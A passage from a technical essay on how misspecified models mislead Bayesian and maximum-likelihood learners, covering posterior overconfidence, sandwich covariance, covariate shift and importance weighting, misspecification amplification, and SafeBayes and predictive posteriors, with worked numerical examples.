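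Convergence can be slow when two models are almost equally wrong. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, toss a fair coin and compare heads probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6. Because 0.42 is closer to the truth, its posterior probability must eventually approach 1. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse value has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets, and the chance of such a mistake stays above 1% until there are more than 11,000 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." This overconfidence requires models that err in opposite directions. When they compared 0.4 with 0.42, which are both too low, the less wrong value dominated.

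### Confident winners in real data

Bayesian programs that reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA often give one tree a probability close to 100%, but changing the evolutionary model or the species sampled sometimes produces similar support for a conflicting tree. Yang and Zhu suggest that comparing models that are nearly equally wrong may be a major cause of this, though they do not show that it explains any particular tree.

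Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar behaviour in economics. An influential study had compared nine versions of a macroeconomic model and given one a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times to imitate data sets the economists might have had. In 35% of the resamples, one version's probability exceeded 99%, but that version varied among five of the nine. They found the same instability in a study of speech processing, where the original analysis had identified with certainty which brain region received the sound. Some of the resamples gave conclusive evidence for a different region.

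An analysis of linear regression suggests that the log-odds between two models vary most from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has flexibility that the other lacks, and when both understate the noise. How wrong the models are does not directly enter the formula for this variation, but it matters because badly misspecified models can differ more from one another.

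*Likelihood ratio model selection* argues that such instability hardly affects Bayesian averaging, because it doesn't matter which of several nearly equivalent models gets the weight. That is true when the models make similar predictions. The two wrong coins have the same average loss but make very different predictions, so a learner that puts all its weight on one of them loses the benefit of combining them.

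### The posterior has the wrong width

Most models have continuous parameters, and usually one value, θ*, fits best. The posterior then has the right centre, but its width is generally not an accurate measure of how far the estimate might be from θ*.

The score is the derivative of log p_θ(x) with respect to θ, and its sign is the direction in which an observation pulls the estimate. Let J be the variance of the score at θ* under the true process, and let V be the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*, which is minus the average second derivative of log p_θ(x).

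At the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, the scores of the n observations add up to zero. Expanding that sum around θ* gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (average score at θ*) / V.

The average score has mean zero and variance J/n, so the variance of θ̂ from one sample to another is about J/(nV²). With several parameters, J and V are matrices and the formula becomes

sandwich covariance = V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n,

so called because J lies between two copies of V⁻¹. The posterior covariance, by contrast, is V⁻¹/n. Bayes' rule takes the curvature of the log-likelihood as the measure of precision and never looks at how much the scores actually vary. If the model is well-specified, J equals V and the two formulas agree. Otherwise they generally differ.

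Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes Gaussian data with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, when the true variance is σ². Here V = 1 and J = σ². The posterior standard deviation is 1/√n, but the actual standard deviation of the estimate is σ/√n. If σ is 3, a 95% posterior interval contains the true mean in only 49% of samples, and more data does not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate. If σ is 1/2, the interval is twice as wide as it should be and almost always contains the mean. They conclude that the coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

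The discrepancy gives Bayesians a reason to adjust their posteriors. In *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, Müller (2013) compared the frequentist risk (the average loss over repeated data sets) of the ordinary posterior with that of an artificial one, a Gaussian centred on the maximum likelihood estimate with the sandwich covariance. He showed that the artificial posterior generally has lower risk in large samples for decisions about the best-fitting parameter value. He also suggested an algorithm for models with many additional parameters that are hard to estimate by maximum likelihood.

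### Surer without being right

The sandwich estimator corrects the uncertainty about θ* without bringing θ* any closer to the truth. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2024) raises this problem for economics, where researchers can now attach valid error bars to the best-fitting value but still do not know how it relates to the quantity they wanted to measure.

The sandwich correction does not fix a misspecified model's predictions. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* gives another example, in which the data come from the same two Gaussians as before, but the learner fits a single Gaussian with any centre and a variance fixed at 1. Its estimate of the centre converges to zero, which is the correct average. The true variance is 2, so the learner becomes certain that the data vary less than they do, and its 95% prediction intervals contain only 83% of new observations. The sandwich correction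 would make the interval for the centre about 41% wider, but with plenty of data that interval is tiny, and the forecast is still a Gaussian with variance 1.

McLatchie and colleagues contrast this with how scientists react to a persistent anomaly. The standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion rate for the universe that conflicts with some measurements. More measurements of the same kind would keep narrowing a Bayesian posterior over the model's parameters, but they do not make cosmologists more confident in the best-fitting values, because no parameter values account for the conflict.

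*Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* acknowledges that a sensible statistician would compare the fitted model with the data, see that they look nothing alike, and change the model. But that comparison is not part of Bayesian updating, and it works only where there are data. For the straight line fitted to stopping distances, ordinary variation between stops could easily hide the small misfit at the measured speeds, and the comparison would miss the large error at motorway speed because no stops were measured there. The best-fitting line also depends on which speeds were measured.

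## Why the best fit on training inputs can fail on other inputs

Suppose one person measures stopping distances at speeds between 10 and 15 metres per second, and another measures them between 25 and 30. If each fits a straight line, the first will find that each extra metre per second adds about 2.8 metres, and the second will find that it adds about 4.9. Each line is the best fit for the speeds measured, but it predicts poorly in the other range. If both people had fitted quadratics, then with enough data both would have arrived at v + v²/14, where v is the speed. The third premise of the argument, that the best-fitting member of a model family can be far wrong on other inputs, therefore depends on the family not containing the true relationship, which here is quadratic.

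### Shimodaira's result

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when a change in the input distribution matters for maximum likelihood. Tian gives a short proof for well-specified models. Suppose the true process is the member of the class with parameter θ*. At any single input x, the expected extra log loss from using some other θ is

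average over y of [log p_θ*(y | x) − log p_θ(y | x)] = KL(p_θ*(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x)) ≥ 0.

So θ* does at least as well as every other value at every input. The expected loss is an average of the losses at single inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. Covariate shift changes these weights, but θ* minimises the average for any weights.

If the model class lacks the true process, generally no value of θ is best at every input. A straight line can match a curve exactly at two points, but then it misses at others. Training minimises the average divergence over the training inputs, which trades larger errors at rare inputs for smaller errors at common ones. Under a different input distribution, a different value of θ usually minimises the average.

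The proof shows that θ* is a best value on the training inputs, but other values may be just as good. If someone measures stopping distances at a single speed, every line through the average distance at that speed fits equally well. Tian also requires the training loss to curve upwards around θ*, so that the data can identify it. A very flexible model class can contain the truth and still fail this requirement.

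In least-squares regression, the same function minimises the expected squared error on the training and test inputs if the model class contains the true average of y at each x, even if the model is wrong about the rest of the distribution of y. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, call a regression model that meets this condition correctly specified, and *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) uses the same definition.

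### A line fitted to a curve

Let the true relation be y = x², without noise, and let the model class contain all straight lines. If the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. On that interval, its mean squared error is about 0.0056, and it is never off by more than 1/6. Between 1 and 2, the same line has a mean squared error of about 1.34, roughly 240 times larger. At x = 2, it predicts about 1.83, but the true value is 4.

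The class contains a good line for the new range, 3x − 13/6, which again has a mean squared error of 1/180 between 1 and 2. In general, the best line for inputs uniform between a and b has slope a + b and a mean squared error of (b − a)⁴/180, so lines approximate this curve equally well on every interval of the same length. The error of 1.34 is the sum of 1/180, the smallest error any line can have on this range, and 4/3, which comes from using a line chosen for other inputs. More data between 0 and 1 would only determine x − 1/6 more exactly and narrow its error bars.

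Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 2 and the test inputs are uniform between 1.5 and 2. The best line for the training inputs is 2x − 2/3, which has a mean squared error of 0.089 in training and 0.110 on the test inputs. This failure is much milder than in the first case, but the best line for the test range, 3.5x − 73/24, has an error of only 0.00035. This time the training data are enough to find this line, because a quarter of them lie in the test range.

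### Weighting the training data

Importance weighting is the standard way to find that line. Let w(x) be the density ratio, the test density of an input divided by its training density. Then for any loss,

average over test inputs of loss(x) = average over training inputs of w(x) × loss(x).

Multiplying each training example's loss by w(x), the ratio of the test density to the training density at x, makes the average training loss an estimate of the average test loss. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, these weights are optimal if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are optimal if it is correct. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two.

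In the second example, the training density is 1/2 from 0 to 2, and the test density is 2 between 1.5 and 2. The weights are therefore 4 in the test range and 0 elsewhere. Weighted least squares fits only the quarter of the data in the test range and reduces the error there from 0.110 to 0.00035. The new line fits much worse elsewhere, and its mean squared error over the whole range is 1.60. If the data were noisy, the line would also be less precise because it uses only a quarter of the observations.

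Weighting can't help in the first example, where the ranges do not overlap. Every training input has a test density of zero, so every training example gets a weight of zero and all lines have the same weighted loss. At the test inputs the density ratio is infinite, and Tian describes this as not fixable in general. No other method can determine the curve beyond 1 from the training data alone. A curve that follows x² up to 1 and then continues as the straight line 2x − 1 would produce the same training data, and so would one that follows x² up to 1 and then stays at 1. Choosing among them requires an assumption about the shape of the curve, for instance that it is quadratic throughout.

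Even with overlap, the density ratio has to be known or estimated from a sample of test inputs. The obvious method is to estimate the two densities separately and divide. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) expect this to work badly because densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, so they propose a way to estimate the ratio directly. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi point out that errors in the estimated ratio carry over into the fitted parameters and can slow their convergence. Their method also estimates the regression function, and it converges to the right answer if the estimate of either the ratio or the regression function does.

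Large weights are also a problem, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the fit. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, study weights of the form w(x)^λ, where λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares and λ = 1 gives full weighting. If the linear model is correct, every λ leads to the same parameters given enough data, and weighting usually just adds variance. If the model is misspecified, a λ below 1 may give a compromise that doesn't suit the test inputs, but a larger λ can make the estimate less stable. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit the model with several values of λ and average the fits, choosing the mixture by its estimated error on the test inputs.

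They tried this on simulated data, fitting a linear model to a function with cubic and interaction terms. Ordinary least squares did well when the sample was small and noisy, and stronger weighting became more useful as the noise fell. They also fitted linear models to records of US births in 2016 and used them to predict birth weights in 2024. With samples of 50 to 200 births, full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and their average did best. The differences were small: with 50 births, squared error was higher than that of the best method in each trial by an average of 0.0142 kg² for full weighting, 0.0112 for no weighting and 0.0103 for the average. In samples of this size, weighting presumably increased the error from variance by more than it reduced the error from bias.

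A bigger model can reduce misspecification without weighting, but Sugiyama and colleagues point out that too complex a model has a huge variance, so in practice one has to choose a model of intermediate size. People usually choose by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out training data. Under covariate shift, the held-out inputs are distributed differently from the test inputs, so cross-validation needs weighting too.

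### When the class contains the truth

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended Shimodaira's result to finite samples. They showed that, under certain conditions and with high probability, the extra log loss of maximum likelihood on the test distribution is at most of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of training examples, Tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs. They describe how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The trace is large when the test predictions depend heavily on some combination of parameters that the training inputs barely constrain. Ge and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in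 this setting by more than a constant factor.

Their bound does not require a finite density ratio, so it applies even to the example where the ranges do not overlap. Suppose someone fits a quadratic to noisy observations of x² between 0 and 1. The trace is 3 if the test inputs come from the same range, one for each parameter, and 255 if they lie between 1 and 2. For least squares, the expected extra squared error is approximately the noise variance times the trace, divided by n. With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, this gives the following errors between 1 and 2:

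| Observations between 0 and 1 | Fitted quadratic | Fitted straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 1.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.0023 | 1.34 |

With 16 observations, the quadratic, which is the correct class, does no better than the misspecified line. No one could tell from the errors alone which came from misspecification and which from too little data. With more data, only the quadratic's error goes to zero.

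Ge and colleagues found that ordinary maximum likelihood is no longer optimal when the model is misspecified. Weighted maximum likelihood is optimal in certain worst cases if the density ratio is bounded. They nevertheless think the well-specified case is becoming more relevant, because large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified.

This is a reasonable hope, but the theorem by Ge and colleagues does not establish it for neural networks. The main version assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, but a network's loss has many. They also report that, for some model classes that a fixed number of parameters can't describe, other researchers have proved ordinary training suboptimal under covariate shift even when the class contains the truth. Being approximately well-specified is also a much weaker condition than being well-specified.

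### How a small misspecification grows

Amortila and colleagues study a class that is only slightly wrong. It contains a function f̄ that stays within ε of the true mean at every input, and the density ratio is at most C. The learner knows nothing else about the test distribution. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of least squares on the test inputs is at most of order

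Cε² + C log(|F|/δ) / n,

where |F| is the number of functions in the class, which they assume to be finite.

The proof starts with the training inputs, where f̄ has a mean squared error of at most ε², so least squares selects a function whose training error is not much larger. Any input is at most C times as common in the test distribution as in the training distribution, so the selected function's test error is at most C times its training error. The second term disappears as n grows, but the first remains. Amortila and colleagues use a class of two functions, like the pair compared earlier, to show that no proof can remove the factor C for least squares, even though f̄ itself has an error of at most ε² on any test distribution.

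Let ε be 0.05 and C be 50. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and each output is a fair coin toss, so the correct prediction is 0.5 everywhere. The test inputs are uniform over the lowest 2% of that range.

| | Good function | Bad function |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on the lowest 2% of inputs | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Prediction on all other inputs | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared error in training | 0.00250 | 0.00245 |
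| Mean squared error in the test | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |

The bad function has a slightly lower training error, so least squares selects it once there are enough data. It then predicts an 85% chance of heads for a fair coin on every test input. If we raise that prediction towards 85.4%, least squares still selects the bad function, and the function's test error approaches Cε² = 0.125. This is 50 times the good function's error, a factor called the misspecification amplification.

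This mechanism differs from the one in the straight-line example. Here, a single function is good on both distributions, and the test inputs do occur in training, though rarely. In the straight-line example, every line differs from x² by at least 0.5 somewhere between 0 and 2. The error of 0.110 between 1.5 and 2 is below the corresponding ε² of 0.25, so it involves no amplification. It arises because no line fits well over the whole range.

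Blending the two functions does not solve the problem. With the bad function at its limiting value of 0.854, the blend with the lowest training error weights the two functions equally, and its test error is 0.041, 16 times that of the good function. Minimising the largest training error instead of the average fails when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a coin lands heads a quarter of the time and the two candidate forecasts are 1/4 and 1/2. After the first head, the largest error is 3/4 for the correct forecast and 1/2 for the wrong one, so this method selects the wrong one. Importance weighting would work, but it requires knowing the test distribution.

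Amortila and colleagues propose a method called disagreement-based regression. For two functions f and g, let W(x) be 1 where their predictions differ by at least τ and 0 elsewhere. The method selects the f that minimises

max over g of (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

The method compares each candidate with every other candidate, using only inputs where the two clearly disagree. The threshold for clear disagreement, τ, is 3ε, which is 0.15 in the example. The good and bad functions differ by 0.05 on most inputs and by 0.30 on the lowest 2%, so only the lowest 2% counts. The good function is far better on those inputs and wins the comparison, because the bad function's slight advantage on all other inputs is ignored.

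The same idea works for larger classes. Where a candidate f differs from f̄ by less than 3ε, it is within 4ε of the truth, so ignoring those inputs is fairly safe. Where they differ by more, f has a larger error than f̄, and no success elsewhere can make up for it. Amortila and colleagues prove that the test error is at most

17ε² plus a term of order C log(|F|/δ) / n.

With unlimited data, this guarantees an error of at most 0.0425 in the example, compared with a worst case of 0.125 for least squares. Because of the factor of 17, the guarantee is better than that of least squares only when the density ratio is above 17. The factor can be reduced to 10, but the second term then shrinks more slowly as n grows.

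The method also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn rewards. A program that learns from records of someone else's decisions will encounter different situations once it acts on its own, which is a form of covariate shift. Under the paper's assumptions, if disagreement-based regression replaces least squares in an existing algorithm, the misspecification error no longer depends on the density ratio.

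This solution is theoretical for now. The filter W makes the optimisation non-smooth and non-convex, and the method does not appear computationally tractable. It matters here mainly because it shows that amplification is partly a fault of the training method. In the two-function example, the data and the class are good enough for accurate predictions, but least squares still fails to make them.

The result also weakens the case for treating large models as well-specified, because density ratios can be enormous when inputs have many features. Suppose inputs have 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the training inputs and 60% of the test inputs. An input with all 100 features is then 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, times as common in the test distribution as in the training distribution. For a typical test input the ratio is only about 7, so the actual error may be small.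 But a bound that uses the largest ratio is useless here, even if ε is small.

### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, explain why these results may not carry over directly to neural networks. A line fitted to a curve has to make errors somewhere, and importance weights influence where. A large network can often classify every training example correctly, so it does not have to trade one error against another. Similarly, if a regression network passes through every training point, its squared error is zero at each of them, so the weighted total is zero whatever the weights are.

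Byrd and Lipton tested this by training a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights clearly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, they could not distinguish the results of most weightings from those of unweighted training. They found the same pattern with BERT, a language model, trained to identify whether two sentences have the same meaning. Penalising large network weights restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments with similar results. The experiments weighted whole classes, as one would for label shift, so they are only indirect evidence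 about covariate shift.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of why the effect of importance weights fades during training, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) traces the fading to the usual loss function. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin m, the log loss on that example is approximately e^(−m). Weighting the example by 256 then has the same effect as reducing its margin by log 256, or about 5.5, which matters less and less as training continues and the margins grow. With a loss that falls like 1/m, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which remains important however large the margins become. In experiments with losses of this second kind, weighting worked again, with accuracy comparable to or better than that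 of well-tuned alternatives.

Weighting works differently in these experiments than it did for the line, because many settings of the network fit all the training examples and the weights influence which one training reaches. If that choice determines how well the network does on unfamiliar data, the problem is underspecification. Byrd and Lipton's results hint at this. They trained networks on the same images with the same class weights but different random starting points. On test images of cats and dogs, 78% of these networks agreed on the label on average. On images of other things, such as ships and frogs, 71% did. Because the training data did not determine how to label such images, the labels depended partly on chance in training.

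A perfect fit to the training data does not show that the model class contains the true process. Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels, and their networks could still separate the training examples by label. A network that memorises wrong labels fits the sample without finding the process that generated it. With enough further data from the same noisy process, a network of fixed size could no longer memorise everything. It would again have to accept errors on some inputs to reduce errors on others, and the results about misspecified model classes would apply to it.

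Linear models with more parameters than observations make the same point in a form that one can calculate. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, consider an output that depends on some inputs the model sees and others it doesn't. Let c be the number of parameters per observation, σ² the noise variance, B the strength of the signal from the observed inputs and T that from the missing ones. If all inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the relation stays the same and c is above 1, the prediction error in large samples is

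(σ² + T)/(c − 1) + (1 − 1/c)B + T.

The model fits its training data perfectly, but the missing inputs still add T to its error, and adding parameters for the observed inputs would not remove T. Coqueret and Laguerre call this misspecification. When the missing inputs are independent of the observed ones, however, they act only as extra noise, and the model class still contains the correct mean. This noise makes predictions worse on familiar and unfamiliar data alike, so it cannot explain a gap in error between the two.

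The gap in Coqueret and Laguerre's analysis comes from a change in the relation between inputs and output, which adds a term to the error. They suspect such changes in the stock market, where the monthly return of a forecasting strategy with many parameters varied from about 0.5% in 1975–1989 to 7% in 2005–2019. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies another misspecified linear model, with no change in distribution. It finds that a single dominant direction in the inputs can lower or raise the error, depending on how the output relates to it. Misspecification can therefore affect a large model's accuracy even when the distribution does not change.

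For networks, then, the third premise may or may not hold, depending on the case. A network that cannot avoid errors on its training distribution may concentrate them on inputs that later become common, as in the two-function example. Amortila and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice and how much harm it does.

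## Why Bayesian averaging does not find the best mixture

A Bayesian learner averages over many functions instead of relying on a single fitted one, as the learners in the last section did. The fourth premise of the argument is that this averaging does not correct a bad fit.

### Averaging and combining

In 2000 Pedro Domingos compared several ways of combining classifiers on benchmark data sets and found that Bayesian model averaging did worst. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that this was unsurprising. He describes Bayesian averaging as "soft model selection" because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data.

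Minka's example has three overlapping circles in a plane. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Under each of the three hypotheses, class "o" is the inside of a different circle. All three are wrong, but an equal vote among them classifies every point correctly. The circles are not quite symmetrically placed, so one hypothesis matches the labels slightly better, and Bayesian averaging shifts weight toward it as data arrive. Accuracy on test data therefore falls as the training set grows. Minka adds that the weight would eventually go to the better hypothesis even if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

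Minka thinks this kind of mismatch may explain all of Domingos's results, though he did not check the benchmarks. He proposes keeping Bayes' rule but changing the hypotheses. If each hypothesis is a weighted combination of the three circles, the posterior converges to the equal vote, because the equal vote is now one of the hypotheses.

### The loss of the average

The same distinction appears in the mathematics of log loss. Let Q be any distribution over the parameters, and let P_Q be the prediction that averages the members with weights Q. Because minus the logarithm is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives, for every observation x,

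−log P_Q(x) ≤ average under Q of [−log p_θ(x)].

The left side is the loss of the average, and the right side is the average loss of the members. The difference between them, the Jensen gap, is zero only if all members with weight in Q give x the same probability.

As an earlier section explained, with enough data the posterior minimises the right side by putting all its weight on the member with the lowest loss. But the learner predicts with P_Q, so its performance depends on the left side, which a spread-out Q may make smaller.

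Take the earlier example in which half the data come from a Gaussian centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, both with variance 1, and the learner fits a single Gaussian with variance 1. The expected losses per observation, in nats, are:

| Weights on the centre | Average loss of the members | Loss of their average |
|---|---|---|
| All on 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Half on −1, half on +1 | 2.42 | 1.76 |

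The posterior converges to the first row, which has the lower average loss, even though the second row reproduces the true process exactly, so no forecast can beat it. This happens because Bayes' rule weights each member by how well it predicts on its own, and the members at −1 and +1 each predict much worse than the member at 0.

In *Learning under Model Misspecification*, Masegosa proves that minimising the average loss of the class's members also gives the best mixture if and only if no mixture beats the best single member. This condition can hold even when the class is misspecified. Suppose the class contains every coin with a heads probability of at least 0.6 and the real coin is fair. Every mixture of these coins also gives heads a probability of at least 0.6, so no mixture beats the 0.6 coin. Masegosa's broader statement, that Bayesian averaging is suboptimal whenever the class is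 misspecified, is therefore too strong, because some mixture must also beat the best single member.

### A posterior that favours overcomplex models

In the cases so far, the posterior settles on one member when a mixture would be better. Grünwald and van Ommen found something close to the opposite. In their polynomial example, described in an earlier section, half the data points lie exactly at zero. The main experiment in the 2017 version of their paper instead uses up to 50 separate input variables.

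In the control condition, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the output is

Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

where the noise has variance 1/40. In the misspecified condition, a fair coin decides the type of each observation. On heads, all the inputs and the output are exactly 0. On tails, the formula above applies but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance is again 1/40. The learner averages over 51 linear models, which use the first 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 50 inputs, with a prior that declines slowly as the number of inputs grows. All the models assume that the noise variance is the same everywhere. In both conditions, the model with four inputs contains the true mean function.

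Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. In the control condition, Bayesian averaging had a low squared error, identified the right number of inputs and estimated its own accuracy correctly. In the misspecified condition, the posterior moved towards models with far too many inputs. The squared error was high, and higher than the method predicted, so the method was also overconfident.

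With a very large sample, the posterior did recover. Allowing the learner to use up to 100 inputs made recovery take much longer, but made essentially no difference in the control condition. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that the posterior would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited, which their experiments suggest but do not prove. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that Bayesian inference can fail permanently in a more artificial classification problem.

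They call their own data "evilly chosen", and the effect is smaller when the easy points have a little variance. But Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting in real measurements of daily maximum temperature at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, both of which appear to have uneven noise.

### How bad members make a good mixture

A result that goes back to Andrew Barron seems to rule this failure out. For independent data and a prior with enough weight near the best-fitting member, the Bayesian average satisfies

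average over the first n predictions of expected KL(truth ‖ Bayesian average) ≤ KL(truth ‖ best-fitting member) + a small term,

where the small term is of order (log n)/n in this experiment. In log loss, then, averaging does at least about as well as the best member over the long run, even under misspecification. This is a real guarantee, and it limits how much premise 4 can claim about familiar data.

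The inequality constrains only the average, so it can hold in two ways. The posterior may concentrate near the best member of the class, or it may put its weight on bad members whose mixture is closer to the truth than the best member is. The second case requires a non-convex class, meaning one that does not contain all mixtures of its members. Linear regression with Gaussian noise is non-convex as a set of probability distributions, even though the average of two lines is a line, because a mixture of two Gaussians with different means can have two peaks.

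In the experiment, the mixture gains by reproducing the uneven noise. When all the inputs are zero, the coefficients that multiply them have no effect on the prediction, so uncertainty about the coefficients widens the predictive distribution everywhere except at these easy points. A posterior over complex models can combine a small noise variance with many uncertain coefficients, which gives narrow predictions at zero and wide ones elsewhere. The true process also has this pattern of noise, but no single model in the mixture does. The mixture's central prediction away from zero is still poor, and squared error measures only the accuracy of the central prediction.

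Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression when the Bayesian average has a lower total log loss than the best member of the model, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. In one run, this lasted until about the hundredth observation. If the model and prior were right, the probability of a lead as large as the one at around 90 observations would be below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A learner who calculated this probability would know that something was wrong with the model.

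However, in the 2014 version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen state that "standard Bayes is just fine" for anyone who cares only about log loss on familiar data. The fault they found is in the estimate of the mean, and it differs from the one Minka described.

### SafeBayes

Their repair is a tempered posterior,

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η,

with a power η below 1, so that each observation counts for less. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the learner never moves from the prior.

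To see why a smaller power can help, let f* be the true density, f_θ the density of a member and f_best that of the best-fitting member. Define a new class with the densities

f*(x, y) × [f_θ(y | x) / f_best(y | x)]^η.

For the best-fitting member the ratio is 1, so the new density is f* and the new class contains the truth. In the posterior for this class, f* and f_best cancel because they do not depend on θ, which leaves the tempered posterior above. The argument works only if none of the new densities integrates to more than 1, which in this regression problem is true for every η below some critical value. Tempered updating is then ordinary updating in a well-specified class, so by the usual theorems it converges to the best-fitting member. Writing this class down would require knowing f*, but the argument requires only that the class exists. Tempering slows learning by a factor of roughly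 1/η.

The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so SafeBayes estimates a good η from the data. The experiments used 25 candidate values, from 1 down to 1/256. For each candidate, the algorithm goes through the observations in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones and records

average under that posterior of [−log f_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

for the next one. It then picks the η with the lowest total. This is the average loss of the members, the right side of Jensen's inequality. The more obvious choice is to score the loss of the average, but hypercompression makes that low at η = 1, where the members are bad. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η in this more obvious way, the predictions did not improve.

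SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 in the polynomial example. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations under misspecification as in the control condition to reach the same squared error. That is as good as one could expect, since half the observations carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. In one experiment with a single 50-input model, it did better than ordinary Bayes even though the model was correct. The prior was misspecified, since it implied much larger coefficients than the true ones, and learning more slowly helped there too.

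SafeBayes does not solve every problem of this kind, as Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the supplementary material to their paper. It also makes the posterior concentrate around the best single member, which Masegosa argues is the main reason Bayesian predictions are suboptimal under misspecification. Both positions can be right, because Grünwald and van Ommen are looking for the best single member and Masegosa for the best mixture. With enough data, SafeBayes gives the correct mean function in the main experiment, but it still predicts a noise variance of 1/40 everywhere, when the true value is 0 at half the points and 1/20 at the rest.

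*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, reports a follow-up study that found the same inconsistency in Bayesian neural networks. It appeared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples from the posterior itself, and variational inference removed it. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, so this result does not show that Bayesian averaging itself avoids the inconsistency. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, found that variational inference and other common approximations lose information from old data when they receive new data in stages, which exact Bayesian updating does not do. Variational inference may remove the inconsistency because the simpler distribution can't represent the mixture of bad members that causes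 it, but this is only a guess.

### Scoring the average itself

Other researchers keep the mixture and change what the posterior minimises. Masegosa starts from a tighter form of Jensen's inequality,

loss of the average ≤ average loss of the members − V(Q),

where V(Q) measures how much the members disagree about the probability of each observation:

V(Q) = average over x of [variance under Q of p_θ(x)] / [2 × (largest p_θ(x) in the class)²].

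Masegosa's method minimises the right side on the training data, plus a term that keeps Q near the prior. The objective now rewards a distribution for spreading its weight over members that disagree. He proves that, with unlimited data, the result is at least as good as the Bayesian one, and equally good if the class is well-specified.

"At least as good" can mean no improvement at all. For an equal mixture of the two wrong coins discussed earlier, V is 0.031 nats, about half the true Jensen gap of 0.059, which is enough to favour the mixture over either coin. But in the example with two Gaussians, V is always less than 40% of the increase in average loss that comes from spreading the weight, so the minimum is still the single member at 0. Masegosa's illustration applies a tighter variant of the bound to a linear regression that assumes too little noise. There the method spreads its weight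 over many intercepts, which widens the predictions to fit the data.

PAC-m, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2022, gets closer to the loss of the average by drawing m members from Q, averaging their predictions and taking the loss of the result. With m = 1 this is the ordinary average loss. In the example with half the weight on −1 and half on +1, two draws coincide half the time, so the expected loss for m = 2 is 2.09, midway between the average loss of 2.42 and the loss of the average, 1.76. This is still higher than the single best member's loss of 1.92, but it approaches 1.76 as m grows. McLatchie and colleagues point out that both Masegosa and Morningstar's group approximate twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution Q, and that this reduces accuracy.

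The predictively oriented posterior of McLatchie and colleagues uses the loss of the average directly. With log loss, it is the distribution Q that minimises

−(1/n) Σ log P_Q(xᵢ) + KL(Q ‖ prior)/λ,

where λ grows roughly as √n. (The paper also covers other ways of scoring predictions.) As data accumulate, the prior's term fades, and what remains is the divergence of the mixture from the truth.

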